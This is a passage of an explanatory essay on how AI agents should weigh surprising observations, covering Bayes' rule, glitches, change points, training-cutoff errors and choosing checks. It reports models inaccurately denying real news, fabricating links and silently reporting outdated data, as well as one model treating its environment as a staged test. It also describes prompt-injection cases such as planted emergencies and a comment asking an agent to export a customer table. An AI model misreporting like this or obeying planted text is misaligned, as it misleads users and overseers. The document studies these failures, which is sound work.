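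Suppose a second reading is 30.2. If the room really jumped to about 30, the probability per degree of that reading is about 0.276. If the first reading was a glitch and the room is still at 20, the sensor must have glitched again and happened to land near the same value. The probability per degree of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is about 2,760, which turns odds of 1 to 10 into odds of about 276 to 1 in favour of a real jump. The agent was right to barely change its estimate after the first reading, but it should now move it to about 30.1.

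This assumes that glitches are independent. A second reading near 30 is just as likely if the sensor is stuck there as if the jump is real. If every glitch were of this kind, the odds would stay at 10 to 1 in favour of a fault however many readings the agent took. Even if only one glitch in ten comes from a stuck sensor, stuck sensors are as common as real jumps, so the agent has even odds after two matching readings. Only another instrument that doesn't share the fault can help. Similarly, repeating a query to the same database doesn't help an agent if a wrong clock produced the timestamp.

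### Heavy-tailed errors

The evenly spread glitch is a simple case of a more general idea, heavy tails. The tails of a distribution are its extreme values. A normal distribution has light tails, so the probability of an error falls extremely fast as the error gets larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors are rare but plausible. If a sensor's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example, with a scale of 1 degree, half of them are smaller than 1 degree, but about one in 16 is larger than 10 degrees.

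The table shows what happens to the estimate of 20 when either the sensor's errors or the belief about the room has Cauchy tails and the other stays normal.

| Reading | Both normal | Heavy-tailed sensor errors | Heavy-tailed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 22.3 |
| 30 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| 50 | 35.0 | 20.1 | 49.9 |

If the sensor's errors are heavy-tailed, a reading of 50 moves the estimate less than a reading of 23. The more extreme the reading, the more completely the agent ignores it. If the agent's belief is heavy-tailed instead, an extreme reading overturns it almost entirely.

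In 1973 the statistician Philip Dawid established conditions under which a growing conflict between two sources of information must resolve in favour of one of them, and in 1979 Anthony O'Hagan gave alternative conditions that are easier to check. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) describes the conflict as resolving in favour of the source with the lighter tails. A light-tailed source gives almost no probability to a large deviation, so the deviation is attributed to the other source.

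If the sensor's errors follow a double exponential distribution, whose tails fall off more slowly than a normal curve's but still exponentially, an extreme reading still moves the estimate, but only up to a limit. With a scale of 1, the estimate moves to 21 and no further. If the belief and the errors have equally heavy tails, neither overrides the other, and the agent's updated belief has two peaks, as it did after the first reading of 30.

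O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review five decades of this work. They object that models with normal distributions tend to settle on a compromise that contradicts both sources, as the estimate of 25 did. But they also warn that the proofs "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine practical use. The theorems don't directly apply to an agent reasoning about a shop's servers, but it can still ask the same question, whether its instrument or its belief is more likely to be badly wrong. It should answer from what it knew before the surprise, since afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever answer is more convenient.

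### A rule for starting afresh

When the world changes, old observations can make predictions worse. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, give the example of a friend who walks to a café every day, taking a detour to cross a river. When a new bridge opens, the friend starts arriving earlier. Averaging the new arrival times with months of old ones would give bad predictions for a long time.

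They define the Bayes factor surprise of an observation as

S = p(y | fresh start) / p(y | current belief)

S is the probability of the observation under the original, uninformed belief, divided by its probability under the belief the agent has built up since. When S is above 1, the observation is more probable under the original belief than under the current one.

The agent then mixes two beliefs:

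new belief = (1 − γ) × (current belief updated with y) + γ × (fresh start updated with y)

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = p_c / (1 − p_c)

p_c is the probability that the world changes at any given step, so m is the odds of a change before the agent sees anything. The weight γ ranges from 0 (ordinary updating) to 1 (forgetting everything before this observation).

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule again. S is the likelihood ratio for "the world changed" against "it didn't", so mS is the odds of a change after the observation, and γ is those odds expressed as a probability. The rule is exact in a world that either stays the same or changes abruptly. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore classify the Bayes factor surprise as a measure for detecting change points, the moments when the world changes.

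In the room, a fresh start means a temperature anywhere from 0 to 100, and p_c is 0.1%. Leaving glitches out, the rule gives these weights:

| Reading | S | Weight on a fresh start (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.34 | 0.03% |
| 25 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 26 | 290 | 22% |
| 27 | 7,400 | 88% |
| 30 | 2.6 billion | almost 100% |

After a reading of 25 degrees, the agent gives little weight to a fresh start, but after a reading of 27 it has nearly abandoned its old belief. This threshold depends on how often the world changes. If p_c were 10%, the agent would already give a fresh start a weight of 67% after a reading of 25.

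The threshold also depends on the belief the agent starts from when it starts fresh, and Wang and colleagues say that choosing this belief is often difficult and subjective. Had the agent spread its uninformed belief over 0 to 1,000 degrees, S would be ten times smaller, and the weight at 27 degrees would fall from 88% to 43%. An exact calculation also has to track every time at which the last change might have happened, so it needs more memory with each observation. Liakoni and colleagues derived three approximations that avoid this, and in their simulations these performed about as well as more computationally demanding methods.

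The rule does not account for glitches. After a reading of 30, it discards the old belief almost completely and estimates the room at 30 degrees, whereas the agent that allowed for glitches gave a real jump a probability of only 9%. To account for glitches, the mixture must include the unchanged old belief as a third part, weighted by the probability that the reading was a glitch. The agent should then learn quickly from a large surprise in a world with change points, but learn almost nothing from an equally large one in a world with glitches.

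### How people handle glitches and change points

Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) tested this contrast directly in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*. They had 39 people play a video game in which a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired balls outwards. Players placed a shield on the circle to block the next ball, so they had to work out from earlier shots where the cannon was aiming.

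In one condition, the cannon had a 14% chance on each trial of swinging to a random new angle, and otherwise kept its aim. In the other, the aim drifted slowly, and 14% of the balls landed at a random point on the circle. These stray balls, which the researchers called oddballs, correspond to glitches. Players knew which condition they were in, because they received an explanation and practised with the cannon visible. They then played 240 trials of each condition.

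The researchers measured learning as the distance a player moved the shield towards the last ball, divided by the distance by which the player had missed it. Players learned more from surprising balls when the cannon could swing round, and less when stray balls were common (interaction coefficient 0.71, standard error 0.07). Across the two conditions, surprise had no consistent effect on learning (regression coefficient 0.03, standard error 0.03).

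Recordings of brain activity suggest that noticing a surprise and deciding what to do about it are separate steps. In both conditions, the brain's electrical response about 300 to 700 milliseconds after the ball landed was larger when the surprise was greater. A larger response was associated with more learning in the first condition and less in the second. The researchers found no signal that tracked learning the same way in both conditions.

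A preregistered study with 63 people found the same pattern using colours. Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, asked participants to reproduce two colours they had just seen and predict the next ones. On each trial, each colour sequence had a 15% chance of either a lasting change (a change point) or an oddball, depending on the block. Large errors again led to more learning in the change-point block and less in the oddball block. People's pupils widened more around the time of the next prediction after oddballs than after change points. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people were mentally returning to the old state of affairs.

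Li and colleagues also found that when people reproduced a colour they had seen, they shifted it towards the colour they had predicted, though this bias shrank when the colour was very surprising. Expectations can therefore distort an observation before anyone weighs it as evidence.

Participants in both of these studies knew what kind of surprises to expect. In *Neural Mechanisms Behind Identification of Leptokurtic Noise and Adaptive Behavioral Response* (d'Acremont and Bossaerts, 2016), participants had to find this out for themselves. The 31 students and staff of the California Institute of Technology steered a robot after a target that moved around a circle. On each trial they set a slider between 0, which left the robot where it was, and 1, which sent it all the way to the target. They completed four runs of 200 trials each. Large jumps reversed on the next trial in two of the runs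 and were permanent in the other two. Both kinds of jump came from the same heavy-tailed distribution, so participants could not tell them apart by size.

People adjusted in the right direction in both settings, but not by enough. Compared with the best possible strategy, they responded too little to permanent jumps and too much to temporary ones. Temporary jumps were harder for them, with an excess error over that strategy 67% larger than for permanent jumps. They also took several hundred trials to approach the best response to temporary jumps, whereas their adjustments to permanent ones settled after about 80. Practice reduced their errors by 27% with temporary jumps and by 15% with permanent ones.

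Real work usually mixes different kinds of surprise. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) simulated learners that faced both change points and outliers. Its main model responded almost identically to both at first, then told them apart by checking whether later observations fitted the adjustment it had made. Similarly, in the room example, the odds after one reading of 30 depend on the base rates, and the second reading distinguishes between the explanations. An agent about to delete a database may not get a second reading unless it looks for one.

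### How language models' updates compare with Bayes' rule

A language model doesn't carry out these calculations unless it writes them out, so researchers have to measure whether its beliefs change by the right amount. A common method is to ask the model for the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025) asks for the probability of a claim before the evidence is given, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and the probability of the claim after the evidence is given. It then compares the last answer with the result of Bayes' rule. This tests only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model could pass while being badly wrong about how often sensors fail.

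*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models across five model families updated their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, so the result may not carry over to agents.

A model's updates can also become less Bayesian during a task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the correlation between models' updates and the Bayesian ones in repeated games, and found that it fell as the games went on. Correlation can't show whether updates are the right size, because a model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a perfect correlation. The researchers also checked size. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, updated by about the right amount early on and by too little later. If agents share this tendency, a surprise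 late in a long task is less likely to change their beliefs than the same surprise at the start.

Other models make the opposite error and overreact to new data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models proposed batches of candidates to test and revised their beliefs as results came in. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next revision, because if it could, it would already have revised its belief. The models' revisions were predictable in a way that indicates they changed their beliefs more than each new batch of data justified. The candidates they chose showed the same overreaction, so it wasn't just exaggerated wording in their stated beliefs.

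This seems to conflict with the gene experiments by Zhang and Li, where agents often kept a remembered answer after the data contradicted it. The difference may come from what the models had learned beforehand. A model's training data probably covers many times which genes mark which kinds of cell, but may contain little about which untested molecule will work best. The model could then revise its beliefs too little in the first case and too much in the second. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

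People and models also respond differently to rare outcomes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) had both choose repeatedly between two options. In one task, option B usually gained 1 point but occasionally lost 10. After B lost 10 points, people who had just chosen it switched to A 33% of the time, compared with 22% after a gain. People who had just chosen A also switched to B more often (58%, compared with 48%), even though B had just done badly. Surprise seems to have made people switch regardless of what the outcome implied about the options. The models showed no such effect and mostly chose whichever option had done best in the last round. This gives a single recent outcome too much influence, which is a mistake when that outcome is a glitch.

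A single error is sometimes enough for an agent to revise its beliefs fully and correctly. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct responses to a set of stimuli all switched at once. In some sessions, models inferred this from their first mistake and then responded correctly to stimuli they hadn't yet seen under the new rules. In others, they relearned the responses gradually. Humans also showed both patterns. An agent that can revise all its responses after one observation may therefore not do so every time.

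Some of the most serious errors involve probabilities of exactly zero. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. Over 420 sessions each, both came close to the answers Bayes' rule gave from their own estimates, about as close as people had in an earlier study. But in 99% to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%.

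If an agent gives an observation a 0% chance under the alternative hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and that one observation proves the case whatever the agent believed before. The agent can't allow for a mistaken report or an unusual nurse. Similarly, an agent that gives a disused database a 0% chance of receiving a new order would treat such an order as proof that the copy is in use, without considering an old bookmark or a wrong clock. The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude gave its likelihoods first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%, compared with a median of 95% when it gave them last. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle this better.

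*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) avoids zeros when scoring models by raising any stated probability below one in a million to that value. It also avoids a weakness of the self-consistency tests, which a model can pass by being consistently wrong. It gives every model the same prior and compares the model's answers with an exact Bayesian calculation on the same evidence.

Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule only partly corrects how it updates its beliefs. In the simulated court cases of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, and models still departed from Bayesian behaviour when the prompt asked for it. When the larger models were given an explicit updating rule with its parameters filled in, they shifted in the direction the rule predicted and by roughly the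 predicted amount. Training may help more, since a model fine-tuned on Bayesian examples in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gave answers that no longer depended on the order of the evidence.

### Explanations that nobody listed

These calculations compare explanations on a list, and no agent can list every possible explanation. If the true one is missing, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among those on the list, however poor they are.

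Suppose the sensor reads 150 degrees. The agent assumes that glitches only produce values from 0 to 100, so it rules out a glitch. If the reading were an ordinary error, the room would be at 85 degrees, and the agent's earlier belief and the sensor would each be off by 65 standard deviations. The least improbable explanation left is that the room has jumped to just under 100 degrees and the sensor is wrong by 50. The agent would be almost certain of this, though nobody who looked at the sensor would believe it.

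The usual reply is to keep some probability for "none of these". Faraji and colleagues similarly expect an agent's model of the world to be "simplistic and wrong", and conclude that the agent should be ready to revise it. In the room, the agent could set aside 0.01% for unlisted explanations and spread it over all readings from −1,000 to 1,000. At a reading of 30, this would make almost no difference, because the glitch would still be about 2,000 times more probable than an unlisted explanation. At 150, "none of these" would be by far the most probable explanation. The unknown events in Molineaux and Aha's program were a crude version of the same idea.

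The "none of these" hypothesis makes no specific prediction, so the agent can't use it to estimate the temperature. It is useful as a signal to stop calculating and look for a better explanation. The agent must also judge how much probability to reserve for it. If the agent reserves too little, it forces strange observations into familiar categories, and if it reserves too much, it gives up on explanations that were good enough. Responding to a claim from another person or document also takes judgement because, as *Same Answer, Different Future* points out, Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to update on a stated probability until the agent has a model of the source.

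The reserve helps when every listed explanation fits badly, but not when one fits tolerably and an unlisted one would fit far better. Suppose the sensor reads 68, and then 68 again. The agent would first suspect a glitch and then conclude, by about 276 to 1, that the room had jumped to 68 °C. Its listed explanations fit these readings well enough that it would never consider "none of these". But 20 °C is 68 °F, so somebody may have switched the sensor to Fahrenheit. A language model has probably read about sensors in the wrong units and might well suggest this if asked for other explanations, but nothing in the calculation would prompt the agent to look for any.

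## When the surprise is a claim: true news, error or deception

Many of the surprises an agent meets are someone else's written claims in search results, documents or messages. The agent can't see the event itself, so it has to judge how the text came about. The writer may have reported something true, made a mistake, written a joke or tried to manipulate the reader.

### How a source's mistakes affect the likelihood ratio

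Suppose an agent preparing a morning briefing reads that foreign troops captured a certain president overnight. The agent puts the chance of this on any given night at 1 in 100,000, and the source is right 99% of the time. The agent might conclude that the report is 99% likely to be true, or that it is almost certainly a mistake because the event is so improbable. Either conclusion can be correct, depending on how the source errs.

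If the capture happened, the source would report it with a probability of 0.99. If it didn't happen, the source would have to make a mistake, and the mistake would have to be this particular claim:

likelihood ratio = 0.99 / (0.01 × share of the source's mistakes that are this claim)

The odds beforehand are 1 to 99,999. Three sources that are all right 99% of the time then lead to very different conclusions.

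| Source | Share of its mistakes that are this claim | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the capture happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic service that reports only "captured" or "not captured" | All of them | 99 | 0.1% |
| Website that often publishes sensational rumours | 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9% |
| Careful news agency | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 million | 99% |

When nothing has happened, the automatic service can be wrong only by raising a false alarm, and over 100,000 nights it would raise about 1,000 of them for one real capture. Most of a careful news agency's mistakes are wrong figures, dates and names, and it rarely invents one specific improbable event. With the share in the table, it would invent this capture on about 1 night in 10 million, while a real capture happens on 1 night in 100,000. Its report of a capture is therefore about 99 times more likely to be true than false, so the agent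 can trust it as much as the agency's other reports. The same reasoning applies when people check a lottery ticket against a newspaper, because a misprint was as unlikely to produce their exact number as that number was to win.

An agent won't know these shares precisely, but it can ask what would have to go wrong for this source to publish this claim. If ten websites copy one agency's story, they also copy any mistake in it, so the agent should count them as one report.

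The agent may also have misread its source. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation of agents on professional tasks, describes Claude Opus 4.6 finding the right research paper but crediting it to the wrong institutions. The agent also gave the paper's accuracy on one test, 43.3%, instead of its average, 62.1%. Another model, GLM-5, reversed a paper's main finding. So when a claim in an agent's notes looks startling, reopening the original source is a sensible first step.

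### Why the training cutoff keeps causing surprises

A language model's training data ends at its cutoff date, and people often use the model for a year or more after that. The agent preparing the briefing may therefore need to estimate the chance that the president was captured at any time since the cutoff, not just last night. Over 500 nights, a chance of 1 in 100,000 per night adds up to about 1 in 200.

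Many different events could also have happened since the cutoff. If 1,000 unrelated events each had a 1% chance of happening, about ten would have happened on average, and the chance that none did is less than 1 in 20,000. A model should therefore expect the news to include some unlikely events, even though it can't predict which ones.

To reason this way, a model needs a rough idea of its own cutoff and of today's date, and it often has neither. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoffs that models stated with those that developers published. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, but Anthropic gave January 2025. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, about two years too early. Models probably state cutoffs that are too early because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. Developers' dates are also approximate.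 *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data may cover events from a few months after its published cutoff.

A model may even assume that the current date is earlier than its own training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) cites a user who asked Nano Banana, a Google model with a published cutoff of June 2025, about events in December 2024 and was told that the date was in the future.

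This kind of mistake can affect how an agent reads its tools' output. In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, about a coding session in which the model noticed dates from 2025 and called them "likely just a system clock issue on the user's machine". When the user challenged this, the model apologized and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. An agent with the same mistaken belief about the date could look at the two-minute-old order in the shop's database and blame a correct clock.

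### Chatbots that denied real events

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, while its search tool was off, and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model dismissed his proof as fabricated.

A more serious case followed on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* recounts that, a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked about the operation using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the AI search service Perplexity. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected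 the premise, but Claude and Gemini did not, according to Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

Wired said the wrong answers were to be expected from models with a training cutoff, which was September 2024 for this version of ChatGPT. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the researchers blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a similar explanation, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud".

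One repeated question is weak evidence, since OpenAI could have changed its search rules in those two days. But the cutoff explains why ChatGPT lacked information about the capture, not why it denied it. A model trained on text up to September 2024 would have no record of a capture in January 2026, whether or not it happened. The likelihood ratio of finding no record is therefore 1, so its absence gave ChatGPT no new reason to reject the claim. It should have searched or said that it couldn't tell.

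Fake evidence of the capture was also spreading. *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an AI-generated image of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro. In authentic images, the agents with him wore no fatigues. *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (Dirga, 2026) reports many more fakes. People also make fake pictures of real events, especially when everyone is looking for pictures, so exposing a fake removes one piece of evidence for the event but provides little evidence against it. An AI agent that recognized one of these fakes might easily overlook this and conclude that the capture was fake too.

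By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was giving better answers, though its reasoning was still strange. The post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a user asking who led the US Department of War. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had called the search results a sign of "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it took the current date in its instructions as further evidence that somebody was testing it. The user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but wasted a lot of effort first. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model treated a nonfiction newsletter about 2025 as fiction while editing it.

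In most of these cases, the outcome depended on whether the agent searched. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes how Google's coding agent offered to add references to a website and then supplied links that didn't exist. The agent explained that it thought 2026 was in the future. Google's ordinary chatbot gave the same user several current, working links. When searches failed in *AlphaEval*, agents fell back on outdated training data without warning the reader. One agent that needed details of a company's Series F funding round reported the earlier Series D round instead.

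These reports mostly describe single conversations that people shared because they were striking, so they can't show how often any model denies true news. A chatbot that privately treats the news as hypothetical may do little harm if its answer is right. An agent that acts on such a belief can do more damage, as when a Claude model took a 2026 date as proof that its environment was staged.

### Experiments on memory and documents

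Researchers can study this conflict under controlled conditions. They ask a model a question, record its answer from memory, then ask again with a document that gives a different answer.

Early studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow their memory or a document that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept to their memory 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed the document 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. The earlier study simply swapped one name for another, while the later one used fluent passages written to contradict the model. Some of the reliance on memory in the earlier study may therefore have been a reasonable response to documents that didn't quite make sense.

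*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models accept a false document and how often they reject a true one. The researchers gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, along with documents whose answers they had sometimes altered. When GPT-4o remembered the right answer but the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time. When it remembered a wrong answer and the document was right, it kept its own answer only 4% of the time. Claude Opus followed the wrong document least often, in 31% of cases, and kept its own wrong answer no more often than GPT-4o. All six models were much more likely to accept a false document than to reject a true one. The study used standard prompts for answering from documents, which may have encouraged this.

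The models rejected extreme values more often than modest ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for a certain use, which the original document gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It accepted the document's answer when the document gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also accepted the document's answer more often when they had been less confident in their own.

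Both tendencies roughly follow Bayes' rule if more extreme claims are more likely to be errors. This was always true in *ClashEval*, because the researchers had invented the extreme values. But in news from after the training cutoff, some of the most extreme claims are true. An agent that learned to reject claims only because they were far from its memory would be right to reject the altered drug doses, but it would also reject true reports on the morning of Maduro's capture.

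Later work found that confidence still matters. According to *That's Deprecated!* (2025), models strongly resisted documents about countries' capitals, which they had learned well, but gave way more easily on Olympic winners. Larger models kept closer to their memory. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) uses the term "prior dominance" for a model's excessive reliance on its memory, which may lead it to reject correct outside evidence. A model's confidence may also reflect how often a fact appeared in its training data, but what matters after the cutoff is how easily that fact can change. Many pages named Maduro as Venezuela's president, but they contained no evidence of how long he would remain in office.

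Newer models can also be easily misled by a false claim when it is plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its training alone, but only 33.7% when the supplied text contained a highly plausible falsehood. This fits earlier results from ConflictBank, a set of 533,000 claims with supporting evidence. According to the summary in *MillStone* (2025), those results showed that conflicts that seemed reasonable confused models more than blatant errors did.

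The amount of evidence also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites a 2022 study in which models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorized answers less than 3.6% of the time. Relying on the passages helps when they are independent and correct, but an agent swayed by the sheer number of passages could also be swayed by many copies of the same mistake.

These results suggest that models too readily accept false claims that seem plausible and doubt true ones that don't. Ordinary mistakes are usually plausible, and deceivers try to make their false claims plausible too. An agent that judges claims only by how strange they are will therefore make both errors.

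### Surprises that somebody planted

An attacker can invent a surprise to make an agent abandon its task, for example by planting a message about an emergency, a change of management or new evidence that the task is illegal. This is a form of prompt injection, and it undermines the earlier calculation about sources. A careful news agency makes mistakes by accident, so its mistakes rarely produce a specific improbable claim. An attacker chooses the claim deliberately, so if anyone can write to a source, a large share of its false messages may contain a particular claim because that claim would provoke the agent.

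The agent can learn from such a message without obeying it. If a comment on the shop's fresh order tells the agent to send the customer table elsewhere, the comment doesn't authorize the agent to do so, but it is evidence that somebody can still write to the copy and that somebody may be trying to manipulate the agent.

A message can be evidence against its own claim. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a model that must decide whether a comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam". An ordinary customer has little reason to write that, so the note makes the comment more likely to be spam.

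OpenAI tells its models to treat instructions in tool outputs, attachments and quoted text as information that has no authority by default. Users can delegate authority, though, and someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature probably wants it to follow the project's instruction files. This delegated authority has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on their company's internal wiki, and the page recommends disabling two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrative access. The model should point out that the page may be compromised and ask the user to confirm before changing anything.

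This rule works well for planted orders but doesn't cover planted facts. The message "The live database moved to this server this morning" contains no instruction, but if it's false, it might lead an agent to delete the wrong database. Refusing to take orders from the message wouldn't help, because the agent would be following its real instructions based on a false belief. It still has to ask who could have written the message and what they might gain from it.

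### What developers tell models about unverified claims

In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to judge sources by their reliability. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Claude should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message includes text that supposedly comes from the business running the service, Claude should normally trust that text only as much as it trusts the user.

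However, Anthropic says Claude can be less wary when such text asks for more caution. This makes sense because obeying a false request for caution usually does little harm. If a comment in the shop's database reads "Do not delete, we still use this", the agent can pause and check even if it doesn't know who wrote the comment. But an attacker could use false warnings to keep an agent from finishing anything, so the agent should check whether the comment is true rather than treat it as a permanent ban.

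Guidance about false claims also has to cover claims the user makes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". False premises and unsupported ones call for different responses. For example, ChatGPT's training data contained no support for the claim that US forces had captured Maduro, but that didn't make the claim false.

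Any rule that keeps an agent from being fooled will also make it reject some true news. Suppose an agent meets 100 startling claims in established news outlets, of which 95 are true, and 100 in comment fields that anyone can write to, of which 5 are true. The agent will be wrong about 100 claims whether it rejects them all or believes them all. If it believes the news outlets and rejects the comments, it will be wrong about only 10. But relying on the source gives attackers a reason to break into trusted sources or imitate them, as in the example of the company wiki.

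According to the constitution, clear rules make a model harder to manipulate but often fail in situations nobody anticipated. It mostly favours judgement, with firm rules where mistakes would be severe or where a lack of rules would invite manipulation. For unverified claims, this could mean a firm rule against treating instructions in documents as orders, and judgement about whether the documents' claims are true.

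Training a model to resist deception may also make it slower to accept that the world has changed. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the model's disbelief was a side effect of making it resistant to prompt injection, since attackers often try to convince models of strange things about their situation. The reader offered no evidence for this, but it is plausible.

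## Choosing a check that tells the explanations apart

An agent that can't tell what caused a surprising observation needs more evidence, and some checks provide far more than others. A check is useful only if the possible explanations predict different results.

Suppose the agent working on the shop's database has four explanations for the fresh order. It gives a 40% chance to a developer's dummy order, 40% to a wrong clock, 15% to a query sent to the shop's main database by mistake, and 5% to the copy being live, meaning that the shop takes orders through it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for four checks.

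| Check | Dummy order | Wrong clock | Misdirected query | Copy is live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order again | Same order | Same order | Same order | Same order |
| Compare the server's clock with another | They agree | They differ | They agree | They agree |
| Find out which database the query reached | The copy | The copy | The main one | The copy |
| Look up which database the shop uses | Not the copy | Not the copy | Not the copy | The copy, 90% of the time |

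Rereading the order gives the same result in every case, so the agent learns nothing from it. The lookup in the last row catches 90% of live cases and never raises a false alarm. If it shows that the shop uses the copy, the question is settled. If it finds nothing, the chance that the copy is live falls from 5% to about 0.5%:

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005

The chance stays above zero because the lookup misses one live case in ten, perhaps because a branch of the shop keeps its settings in a separate file. A second lookup would miss the same branch. A different check that was equally accurate but made unrelated errors would lower the chance to about 0.05%.

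### Expected information gain

Statisticians compare checks by their expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

where the sum runs over the possible answers h. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain, and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The expected information gain of a check c is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the check:

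EIG(c) = H(now) − Σ p(r) · H(after result r)

where r runs over the possible results. The agent has to average because, as *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out, the actual gain depends on an answer that nobody has yet when choosing the question. The expected gain is also the average Bayesian surprise of the possible results, so it measures how far the agent should expect its beliefs to move.

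With a 5% chance that the copy is live, the agent's uncertainty about whether it is live is 0.29 bits. The lookup has a 4.5% chance of showing that the copy is live, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 95.5% chance of finding nothing, which would leave 0.05 bits. The lookup is therefore expected to remove about 0.24 of the original 0.29 bits.

The best check depends on the question the agent wants to answer. The next table gives the expected gain for two questions, assuming that exactly one of the four explanations is true.

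| Check | What caused the surprise? | Is the copy live? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order again | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Compare the clocks | 0.97 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Find out which database the query reached | 0.61 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Look up which database the shop uses | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits |

The agent should look up which database the shop uses and find out where its own query went, in case the delete command would go there too. If it only wanted to explain the order, it would check the clock first, because a wrong clock is one of the two most likely causes. But the other is a dummy order, and both are equally harmless for the deletion, so telling them apart hardly helps. The agent can't use expected information gain to work out which questions matter for its task.

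Automated scientists face a similar choice. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that divides the expected gain of an experiment into information about which family of models is right and information about the settings within each family. Without this split, a system with the wrong family could spend many experiments precisely measuring that family's settings.

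A check also tells an agent less if its answer might be wrong. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), agents play a version of Battleship in which they either fire at a hidden tile or ask a yes/no question about the board. When an agent calculates how much information a question would provide, it allows for some chance that the answer is wrong. A question that splits the possibilities evenly provides 1 bit if answers are always right, 0.53 bits if one in ten is wrong, and nothing if half are wrong.

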